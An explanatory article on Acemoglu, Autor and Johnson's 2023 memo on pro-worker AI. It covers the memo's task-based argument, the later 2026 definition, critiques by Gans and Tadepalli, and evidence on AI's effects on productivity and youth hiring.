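# "Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?", the 2023 policy memo by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson

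## What does the memo argue, and where did it come from?

*Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) is a short policy memo on generative AI and jobs by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ChatGPT had made generative AI, which produces text, code and images, famous less than a year earlier. The authors argue that the technology could make the skills of ordinary workers more valuable, including those of people without a college degree. They also argue that companies are mostly steering it toward replacing and monitoring workers, and that the federal government could help redirect it.

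Autor is a labor economist who studies how technology and globalization affect workers. Acemoglu and Johnson published a book on the history of technology in spring 2023 and later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson. Autor, Acemoglu and Johnson direct the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, a nonpartisan research group that focuses mainly on the job prospects of Americans without a four-year degree. According to MIT, it began within Blueprint Labs, another MIT research group, with a founding gift from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The NOMIS Foundation also supported the research. Johnson called the memo the Initiative's "inaugural policy memo" in MIT News' *3 Questions*. The Initiative officially launched in January 2024, four months after the memo. In July 2025, with money from the James M. and Cathleen D. Stone Foundation, it became part of a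 new MIT center on inequality.

The text exists in several versions. The MIT memo is marked as revised on September 19, 2023. In October the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, reissued it as Policy Insight 123. The authors also shortened it into a column for European readers on VoxEU, CEPR's policy site. Most of the changes are minor. An advisory AI division might now sit "at the EU level", and the authors removed the examples from classrooms and clinics. In May 2024 the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative posted a Chinese translation.

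### Work as a bundle of tasks

The memo treats a job as a bundle of tasks, such as diagnosing a fault or drafting a letter, as labor economists had done for some twenty years. Machines seldom take over all of a job's tasks at once. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist. AI might read a mammogram better than the doctor does, but an official list of the job's duties has twenty-six other entries, including comforting a worried patient. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and two colleagues had gone through 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates ChatGPT and is no guide to what AI can do in 2026, though the method of examining jobs task by task has held up better.

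A new technology can automate a task that a person did before, help the person do it faster or better, or create new tasks, as the telephone network created work for operators. One invention may do all of these to the same job. Software that handles the routine part of accounting might leave an accountant free to check its output and advise clients, or it might leave the accountant without work. The outcome depends partly on what the software's makers and buyers set out to do, so Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think policy can make a difference.

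### The two paths

Machines took over spinning and weaving in the eighteenth century, harvesting in the nineteenth, and switchboards and routine bookkeeping in the twentieth. All of this was predictable work in stable surroundings, and tasks that called for flexibility, judgment or common sense mostly stayed with people. Acemoglu and colleagues expected generative AI to change that. They noted that in 2023 it could already write advertising copy, parse legal documents, transcribe doctors' notes and translate. They assumed that firms would automate some of this work, but they objected to an economy that does little besides automate.

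They add that automation can be profitable for a firm without being much use to anyone else. Their example is the phone or computer menus that customers must get through to reach an airline's staff. The airline saves on wages, the customer gets worse service, and the economy produces hardly anything more. In their book, Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so" automation. The people who used to answer the phone still lose their work. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, also tends to fall, because the owners of the machines collect what used to be wages.

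On the other path, AI helps people work better or do things they could not do before. The authors call this "human-complementary" AI and rarely use the phrase "pro-worker" outside the memo's title. They think AI suits this role because computers have already taken over so much routine work. What remains in many jobs is solving problems and making decisions, and the people who do that have too much information but lack the particular piece they need. For example, an electrician might meet a rare fault that she could fix if she could identify it, or a highly trained immigrant might be unable to use her abilities because her English is weak. In both cases, the worker brings most of the expertise and the tool fills a gap.

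Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use history to show that automation and new tasks can go together. As machines pushed more than half of the American labor force out of farming, factories and offices created safer, better-paid jobs. They say automation and new tasks stayed roughly in balance for much of the twentieth century, until some time after about 1970. Since then, automation has continued at the same pace or sped up, while new tasks have appeared more slowly, especially for people without degrees, many of whom now work in cleaning, security or food service.

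The VoxEU column puts the break around 1980 instead. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson don't explain the change, and they kept the phrase "the ensuing five decades", which fits the memo's date but not the column's. They may have been thinking of the rise in inequality, which the memo dates from 1980. The argument holds with either date, but the ten-year difference between two versions of the same text shows that the turning point is a rough estimate.

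The authors see the most promise in three parts of the economy. One is education, where a teacher has to set a single pace for the whole class and individual tutoring costs too much to give everyone. They point to Khanmigo, a tutoring app that guides students through problems with hints instead of giving the answer. Teachers could then spend less time on remedial work. The authors worry, reasonably, that school districts short of money will buy such tools to employ fewer teachers, and nothing in the app prevents this.

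In healthcare, the memo's model is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with further training who diagnoses, treats and prescribes, as only doctors once could. With AI to support their decisions, other nurses and technicians might diagnose routine problems too. The precedent is encouraging. Autor reports in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, that the number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, with median pay of $125,900. They exist because a group of nurses and doctors in the 1960s set up training programs and certification, then fought the American Medical Association over the rules on who may do what. Technology helped only later, through electronic records. An AI tool for nurses would presumably face the same rules and opposition.

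The last group is "modern craft workers", the memo's name for skilled tradespeople such as electricians and plumbers. A tool that draws on many similar cases could help the electrician in the earlier example diagnose the rare fault on the spot, and train her as she works. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson thought these trades were safe from replacement because the work needs dexterity and judgment "far beyond the grasp of current robotics". Autor supported the same view in 2024 by citing the big technology companies' failure to deliver self-driving cars. That example is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers. This does not mean that a robot can rewire an old house, but the safety of the trades depends on the state of robotics and will need checking again.

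### The downward cascade

"Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?" rejects the view that generative AI will reduce income inequality without any help from policy. Some people expected this because earlier computers had displaced clerks and factory workers, whereas generative AI threatened accountants and financial analysts. Lower pay for these professionals should narrow the gap between them and retail workers. The memo's reason for disagreeing, a "downward cascade" in wages, is its most distinctive argument.

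Suppose software takes over most of what accountants do. Their expertise loses its value, so most of the jobs open to them pay less. When they apply for those jobs, employers have more applicants to choose from and can offer lower wages. Some of the people who would have held those jobs then compete with workers who earn even less. Automating accounting therefore lowers pay in other occupations too.

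Something similar has happened before. Autor describes how clerical and production workers displaced by computers moved into jobs that computers could not do, such as cleaning buildings and serving meals, and pushed down wages that were already low. Those workers started in mid-level jobs, however, and it is less certain that accountants would end up in such low-paid work.

The cascade also proves less about inequality than the memo claims. In an invented example, accountants earn $80,000 and shop workers $40,000 before automation. Afterward, the former accountants earn $55,000, and the extra competition has brought shop workers down to $37,000. Both groups are worse off, as the argument predicts, but the ratio between their incomes has fallen from 2 to about 1.5. For that ratio to rise, pay at the bottom would have to fall by a larger proportion than pay at the top. The memo's argument about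 the labor share is stronger, since moving money from wages to the owners of capital does increase inequality overall. In *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, a statement to the US Senate that November, Acemoglu (2023) made a more careful claim, which the cascade does support, that automating high-skill tasks would transfer "some of the burden" to lower-skill Americans.

In the memo's opening summary, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that "Simply displacing workers is never good for the labor market", but a few pages later they concede that very productive automation can benefit workers. When costs fall far enough, people have money left over for other goods and services, and the firms that supply them have to hire. Displaced accountants would then find employers who are short of staff, and wages need not fall. In *Rebalancing AI*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine,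 Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call the general faith in this mechanism the "productivity bandwagon". They distrust that faith but do not deny that the mechanism has worked. Their example, in the text that World Commerce Review reprinted, is the car industry of the early twentieth century, whose growth created jobs in oil, steel and chemicals and later in retail and entertainment.

So "never" is too strong, unless "simply" is meant to exclude every case in which productivity rises a lot. The defensible claim is that the cascade happens when automation saves a little money and creates little new demand. Acemoglu expected AI to be that kind of automation. He told the Senate that it could automate only a subset of the tasks people do, and that people already did some of those tasks quite well, especially the social ones, which left little to gain. In June 2026 he was still telling Fortune (2026)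 that automation raises productivity only where machines are much cheaper or better than people. That principle is hard to dispute, but the subset of tasks AI can automate keeps growing, which weakens a 2023 forecast of small gains.

Even with large gains, the new demand may be for people with quite different skills. The memo gives the example of prompt engineers, whose success does not help an accountant with no talent for that work. Wages can also rise while the labor share falls. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson later kept both concerns but softened their tone. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls automation "not immoral or intrinsically undesirable" and credits it with making things like blood glucose tests cheap and easy, but insists that the losses fall heavily on people whose expertise it devalues.

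### Before and after the memo

Most of the memo's ideas were familiar from its authors' earlier work. Acemoglu (2021), in *Redesigning AI*, a Boston Review forum that the Hewlett Foundation also helped to fund, had already named education, health care and technical blue-collar work as places where AI could create tasks for people. The lead essay, which MIT's business school excerpted as *The AI road not taken*, gives a fuller argument than the memo for why governments should not leave technology to the market and redistribute the proceeds afterwards. Acemoglu argues that innovators ignore benefits that go to other people, and that shared prosperity built mainly on redistribution is "a fantasy". Even in the Nordic countries, he argues, shared prosperity came mostly from good jobs.

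The economist Daniel Susskind replied in Boston Review that Acemoglu had compared automation with climate change but proposed only mitigation and no adaptation. If the effort to redirect AI fails, people will need some other source of income and perhaps of purpose. The memo does not answer this objection, since all five of its requests to the federal government concern steering and overseeing the technology, and none provides for that failure.

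Brynjolfsson, another respondent in the forum, argues in *The Turing Trap* that workers can insist on a share of a firm's earnings and keep a voice in politics when the firm can't do without them, but depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners when machines can replace them. He also doubts that imitating people is the most profitable use of AI. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, he argues, they would have had unlimited clay pots and automatic bloodletting, but no modern medicine.

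*Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 book, uses a thousand years of history to argue that new technology does not automatically enrich everyone. Dizikes (2023), in *New book asks whether the benefits of AI will be shared widely*, retells one of its examples: better farming and building methods allowed medieval England to build cathedrals, but peasants were no richer in 1300 than in 1100. The memo relies on the book to explain why managers and AI researchers favor automation.

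After the memo, Acemoglu added two proposals in the Senate statement, clearer property rights over data and perhaps a new research agency, the "National Institutes of Computing". Autor's Noema essay is more hopeful. He argues that rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs, so the danger is that expertise becomes cheap, and the opportunity is to let more people do part of the work of doctors, lawyers and professors. Those professionals would face new competition, a conflict the 2023 memo does not address.

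Acemoglu made the case again in July 2026 in an Atlantic article, *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*. As the Initiative summarizes it, the article's thesis is nearly the same as the memo's, that digital technology increased inequality over four decades but AI doesn't have to if its makers turn from excessive automation to pro-worker uses. A few weeks later he told Fortune (2026) he was pleased that Brynjolfsson was increasingly calling for the same redirection, which had been his own "bugbear for almost two decades". Brynjolfsson had already been calling for it since *The Turing Trap*, more than a year before the memo.

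## What makes an AI tool "pro-worker"?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson used "pro-worker" only in the title of their 2023 memo. In the text they used "human-complementary" instead, and they formally defined neither term. Their examples of an electrician and a nurse practitioner conveyed the general idea, but not precisely enough for anyone to tell which products fit it.

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues defined pro-worker technologies as "technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding ...". The definition appears in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, a much longer paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution. A tool therefore has to let people do more than before, and their know-how has to be worth more as a result. The paper's authors warn that this is harder than it sounds and that many technologies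 fail.

Value here means market value. Expertise is the know-how that a particular task requires, and it earns a good wage only if it is both useful and scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Children's safety depends on crossing guards, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the work in three days at most. A controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A technology can therefore cut people's pay by making their know-how less scarce, even if their work remains just as useful.

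### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds and illustrate most of them with electricians. A labor-augmenting technology makes people better at what they already do, as when an electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool. A capital-augmenting technology improves an existing machine, as when a lighter, faster stripper replaces the old electric one. Neither moves tasks from people to machines, so the labor share hardly changes. The effect on pay depends on prices. Faster work makes cable installation cheaper, and if the price falls faster than the amount of work grows, electricians earn less.

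A robot that installs the cable itself would be an automating technology. It would reduce the industry's labor share, and the installers' expertise would lose its value whatever job they did next. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson distinguish this loss of expertise from saving labor. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it threatened the storytelling that earns them their living.

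Technology that creates new tasks gives people more work and calls for new expertise. Ethernet, fiber-optic cable and lighting that responds to people in the room, for example, gave electricians new systems to plan, install and maintain. Not all new jobs involve this kind of new work, however. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but almost anyone could learn them quickly and the pay was low. Acemoglu and colleagues consider these jobs closer to an increase in existing kinds of work.

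Expertise-leveling technology lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require more expertise. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen level in moments. Before, one person had to draw blood, another had to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. The task is old, but the technician can now do it and may earn more. The skills of the people who used to do it become less scarce, so they lose out unless they can move on to harder work.

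All five kinds tend to raise productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues differ on them as follows:

| Kind of technology | Example | Wages | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Better electric stripper | Up or down | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
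| Automating | Cable-installing robot | Up or down | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics | Up | Up | Up | Yes |

The successful example is slightly odd because Ethernet gave electricians more complicated buildings to work on, rather than helping them with their work. Most of the AI products in the paper are assistants, which could belong to any of the five kinds or to several at once. The authors say most real technologies are mixtures.

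### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues describe three hypothetical AI products for aircraft mechanics to show the differences within a single occupation. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need specific training and federal certification to work unsupervised.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an uncertified worker what to do, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Pay falls even if airlines respond by hiring more people, because they no longer need to pay for expertise.

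A trained technician uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes to the AMT Assistant, which recommends tests and repairs, does the paperwork and generates practice cases. Technicians can take on rare faults they could not have handled before, which counts as new work. But novices can also take on jobs that used to go to veterans, so the Assistant is partly an expertise-leveling tool, and the authors call it only "much closer" to pro-worker AI.

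AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The industry is growing and hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers don't take work from anyone else. AMT Liftoff is the only one of the three that the authors call unequivocally pro-worker.

Liftoff passes partly because of the assumptions. In a few years its first trainees will be the experienced workers, and a Liftoff II that trains their competitors even faster would hurt them. Acemoglu and colleagues raise this problem but say it "worries us less", since most people dislike competition in practice. That may be true, but it applies equally to the veterans who face competition because of the Assistant. Liftoff could also stop passing even if the software stays the same.

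Schneider Electric, a large electrical company, built an Electrician's Assistant very similar to the tool the 2023 memo imagined. It compares pictures of faulty equipment with a database of past problems and suggests what to try. The one gain the authors report is that engineers finish their maintenance reports in about half the time. Writing those reports was already the engineers' job, so this gain is labor-augmenting. The authors have no data on wages, though they expect demand for engineers and electricians to rise.

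Even the Automator would benefit some people, including those who leave worse-paid jobs to become mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it with ride-hailing apps, which made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets unnecessary. By their count, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. The authors think the apps probably explain both changes. They believe the people who gained an opportunity vastly outnumber the drivers who lost out, but they still don't call ride-hailing pro-worker. Their definition is about the value of expertise, so a technology can leave most of the workers it affects better off and still not meet it.

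### Second thoughts about leveling

In the 2023 memo's summary, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson hoped that AI would boost pay "by leveling workers up". By 2026, "leveling" was the name of an ambiguous category. Nurse practitioners, their 2023 model for health care, now fall into that category because diagnosing and prescribing were already doctors' tasks.

The two positions are partly compatible. The memo was largely about inequality, and a tool that raises nurses' pay at some cost to doctors reduces inequality. In 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues use a stricter test, whether any workers lose, but they don't apply it consistently. They still call it a "central promise" of pro-worker AI that people will be able to do a broader range of tasks, and they say this will almost inevitably bring more competition between workers with different expertise.

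The authors also judge real products more leniently than the five categories suggest. In China, food couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, which is hard for couriers with impaired hearing. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot to its app that turns these couriers' text into speech and the customer's speech into text. According to research the authors cite, these couriers had been getting more bad reviews than others, and the chatbot closed the gap. They then outperformed their colleagues, as one would expect from their greater experience. The authors accept the chatbot as pro-worker because it makes the couriers' other skills more valuable, even though phoning a customer is not a new task and other couriers could already do it.

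Acemoglu defined the term even more loosely in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview recorded in July with the economist Tyler Cowen. He described pro-worker AI as AI that enables workers, such as nurses, journalists and electricians, "to do new or more sophisticated things" by giving them information and expanding their expertise. Because this definition includes "more sophisticated" things, leveling again counts as pro-worker. He still said that automation isn't pro-worker AI. He also said that economists, himself included, were so far using AI mainly to save labor, and that he saw nobody using it to generate ideas they could not have had without it.

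"Pro-worker" has a strict sense, in which no worker ends up worse off, and a loose sense, in which workers can do more and their skills probably gain value. The loose sense fits most of the authors' examples and is closer to what they meant in 2023.

### Can a skill spread and still gain value?

The economist Joshua Gans, who would also prefer technology that sends more income to labor, finds a paradox in the definition. If expertise is valuable because it is scarce, a tool that expands what workers can do makes their abilities more common and therefore cheaper. Gans points out that when only a few people could read and write, they did very well out of it, until universal schooling ended their advantage. If this effect makes expertise-leveling technology ambiguous, it makes universal schooling ambiguous too, yet he can't recall anyone ever saying that universal education was not pro-worker.

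The paradox disappears if demand for the expertise rises along with the supply. Data science barely existed as an occupation before companies began collecting huge amounts of data. In 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. Far more people had the expertise than before, but it still paid well because there was much more work for them to do. New tasks are supposed to work this way, and they have been common in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

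In the 2023 memo, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that between about 1870 and 1970, new jobs in industry and services increasingly rewarded the literacy and numeracy that public high schools were spreading. On this account, mass education was good for workers partly because new jobs that used these skills were available when they left school.

Gans's objection is stronger against the strict sense of "pro-worker". Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is "a rare case" when giving one group of workers new abilities does not bring new competition for another. Even universal schooling might not count as pro-worker in this sense, so the term is too strict to be much use in choosing between products.

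Gans also doubts that anyone can apply the label in advance. One of the paper's examples is a classroom tool, still in development, that would use quizzes and live observation to identify what each student finds difficult, then suggest groups and lesson plans to the teacher. The authors are helping to build it and intend to test it first in India. They expect teachers to need new expertise to use it, and they say schools "might" want to hire more teachers. Gans replies that the tool may instead allow more people to teach effectively, which would make it expertise-leveling, even if it did a lot of good where teachers are scarce. Both outcomes are plausible, and the software's design doesn't determine which will happen.

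### The tool or the economy?

Karthik Tadepalli takes this doubt further in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026). He accepts that expanding workers' capabilities is a feature of a technology, but argues that making their expertise more valuable is not, because that depends on how the rest of the economy responds. The short definition in *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's one-page summary of their paper, is especially open to this criticism. It defines pro-worker technologies as those that make skills and expertise more valuable, and leaves out capabilities.

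Tadepalli's best example is fertilizer. It raises a farm's output without automating anyone's task, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. He also points out that cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work but helped teller employment by increasing the demand for branches, while the iPhone reduced teller employment by making mobile banking possible. The iPhone example is weaker than he suggests. He says that the iPhone "certainly" meets the definition of a pro-worker technology, but a banking app automates things that a teller used to do.

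The number of workers an industry needs after adopting a new tool can depend heavily on demand. Suppose a tool doubles what each worker produces, wages stay the same, and competition halves the price. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly sales respond to price, so halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Since each worker now produces twice as much, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e*−1).

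If *e* is 0.5, as it might be for a basic necessity, an industry with 1,000 workers now needs about 707. If *e* is 1, it still needs 1,000, and if *e* is 2, it needs 2,000. The tool is the same in all three cases, so an inspector could not tell from its design which one to expect. The example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, because real wages would also change.

Acemoglu and colleagues already accept this for tools that speed up existing work. They warn that cable installers earn less if prices fall faster than output rises, which happens when the elasticity of demand is below 1. They add in a note that workers as a whole can still gain when those directly affected lose. Tadepalli acknowledges that their framework allows for ambiguous effects but complains that their rhetoric does not match it.

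Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's remaining defense is the category of new task-creating technologies, which they call unambiguous. But placing a technology in that category requires a judgment about the labor market. Ethernet qualifies because builders wanted it and installing it took scarce expertise. Amazon's warehouses also created new occupations but did not qualify, because plenty of people could do the work. The category describes well what has helped workers in the past, but it is harder to apply to a product that has only just appeared.

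The patent office case shows how hard it can be to judge whether a tool is pro-worker. Since 2021 the US Patent and Trademark Office has been adding AI to the software its examiners use to search for earlier inventions. One tool, More Like This, finds documents similar to those an examiner has already marked as relevant, even when they use different terms. Acemoglu and colleagues give a "tentative yes" on whether it is pro-worker. They ask whether examiners can now do things that were not feasible before, such as deeper comparisons between an application and earlier patents, or only do their existing tasks faster. Tadepalli writes that they acknowledge the answer depends on whether the office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners, but they don't mention hiring.

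Tadepalli has misdescribed the test, but even under the correct version, being pro-worker is not a property of the software. The patent office decides whether examiners use the extra time to make deeper comparisons or to review more applications, and the same tool would serve either purpose.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps for low-wage workers. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their work orders, for instance by suggesting the right product for a grease stain. Amazon uses Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers by phone. The authors guess that the two apps use similar technology, and say that they differ in "intention". They consider the Companion potentially pro-worker because its makers designed it to support autonomy, and they reject Flex because Amazon apparently designed it for control. Yet the Companion also uses cameras to check that cleaners have finished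 the job, and the authors admit that employers might find it more profitable to use it as Amazon uses Flex.

This comparison uses a standard that is not in the definition. Flex does not obviously make drivers' expertise less valuable, since the job requires little of it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson object to how Flex treats the drivers. That is a reasonable concern, but a tool could increase a worker's autonomy while reducing the market value of their skills, or the reverse.

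Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson eventually say that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use technology. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* similarly says that AI can make workers more capable, but only if leaders design and deploy it to augment human judgment. This concedes much, but not all, of Tadepalli's case against the label. Employers and developers can still choose whether a tool trains people or monitors them, even if they can't choose how much more of a product customers will buy when it gets cheaper. Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler that he didn't think a regulator could decide today which AI is pro-worker, and that he didn't want one to try.

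## Does the evidence show that AI can raise the value of workers' skills?

The 2023 memo relies on a reading of history in which automation held down the pay of many American workers, but new kinds of work made up for this until around 1970 or 1980. Acemoglu and Autor themselves did much of the research behind that reading.

### Automation and new work before AI

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) compared groups of workers by how much they specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. The pay of the most specialized groups fell relative to everyone else's. These declines account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades. The result concerns relative pay, and the automation behind it was mostly industrial machinery and office software, so it offers a precedent for AI but doesn't measure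 AI's effects.

New work is harder to measure. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used an index of about 35,000 job titles that the US Census Bureau updates every decade to help its staff classify what people write on their forms. When staff keep finding a title that fits no existing entry, the bureau may add it. The researchers compared successive editions and excluded rewordings, such as "Software applications developer" when "Software developer" was already listed. They estimated that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

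The claim that six in ten workers have specialties that did not exist in 1940 is based on the job titles the Census Bureau has added to its list since then, and it is slightly too strong. The bureau added "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Sommelier" in 2010, but a few people already did both jobs, too few for the bureau to list. The 60 percent is also a rough figure, because the bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assume that if 40 percent of an occupation's titles are new, 40 percent of its workers hold them. When they checked this against individual records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, but the increase was less than one for one.

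Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including factory and clerical jobs in the middle of the pay scale. After 1980, far less new work appeared in those middle-paid jobs. New work for college-educated workers shifted to the professions, while for people without a college education it shifted mostly to low-paid personal and health services. This supports the memo's claim that new work no longer did much to help people without degrees, although the occupations where it appeared changed as well as its pace. Because the study compares two periods of about forty years, it can't show whether the change came closer to 1970 or 1980.

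Autor and colleagues also matched the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. They classified a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced. For example, a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched the tasks of laundry workers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of the occupation that includes nail technicians. New job titles tended to appear where augmentation patents were common, but automation patents did not predict them. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. The pattern held when the researchers used only patents they could trace to breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because inventors were drawn to growing occupations.

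This is good evidence that the direction of technology matters, but demand matters too. New work appeared more slowly in occupations hit by competition from Chinese imports. It appeared faster where an aging population and other demographic changes raised demand, notably in personal services, where few patents helped workers. Tadepalli's objection that the value of a skill depends on the rest of the economy therefore applies to the historical record as well. Occupations with many augmentation patents also tended to have many automation patents, so it may be difficult to encourage one without the other.

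### The three experiments

In September 2023 there was little evidence on generative AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cited three studies as "proof-of-concept" for tools that supplement expertise.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. In 2022 the team hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a simple web server and earned between $20 and $160 depending on speed. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it.

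The memo describes this as "about 56% faster", but 56 percent is the reduction in time, which means the programmers' speed more than doubled. With so few participants, the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. Peng and colleagues checked the quality of the code only with twelve automated tests that it had to pass. Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

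In an experiment published in Science in 2023, the MIT economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. That half took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. As Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson point out, the weakest writers improved most, though they did not catch up with the best.

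*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), is the only one of the three studies set in a real workplace. A large software company gave its customer-support agents an assistant based on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The assistant follows each chat and suggests replies, which the agent can edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. Among 5,172 agents, those with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The memo's figure of 14 percent matches an earlier version of the paper, in which novices and low-skilled agents gained 34 percent. In the November 2024 manuscript, that gain was 30 percent. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

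Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also write that novices with the tool reached in three months a level that had previously taken ten months. In the introduction to the 2024 manuscript, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The proportion of time saved is similar, but the saving is a little over four months rather than seven.

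This study comes closest to showing that AI can build skill. When the AI assistant broke down, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely, so they had apparently learned from it. The assistant also helped most with fairly rare problems. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson hoped a tool could give the same kind of help to an electrician facing an unfamiliar fault.

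All three experiments measured speed or quality, not whether anyone earned more, whether employers wanted more workers, or whether new tasks appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their data do not show wages or overall demand for labor, and that the company might respond by hiring more novices or by developing software to replace them. They also found that weaker agents began to write more like the best ones. This looks like the 2026 paper's category of expertise-leveling, in which a tool makes the best workers' skills less scarce. The experiments show that AI can make novices more productive, but not that it raises the market value of their skills.

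### Productivity, pay and hiring since 2023

Later trials have mostly found smaller gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomized trial inside a company in which developers with AI were about 21 percent faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, every extension of the Copilot experiment to a broader group of programmers has found a smaller effect. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, at three organizations, found roughly half the original gain, and less experienced developers again benefited most. Many of these trials tested assistants much weaker than the coding agents of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current tools can do.

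*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Agents with an AI assistant replied faster and played a larger part in the conversation, even later in the chat, when they no longer had its help. They were evidently doing more than passing on the AI's text.

Employers in the United States seem to be hiring fewer novices in the jobs where AI is most useful, the opposite of what one might expect if AI helps novices most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could take on. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups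 and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19 percent fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay did not change to a comparable degree.

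The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the same kind of data, showed as of October 2026 that employment had fallen substantially among young software developers and young customer-service representatives but had grown among older workers in both occupations. Two of the memo's three experiments were about this kind of work. If AI levels expertise, it should help newcomers and expose veterans to more competition, so this pattern is nearly the opposite of what the experiments would suggest.

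Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is a better substitute for book knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, than for know-how gained through practice. A tool could also make every novice more productive while reducing the number a company needs. In either case, people who can't get hired would benefit little from faster training.

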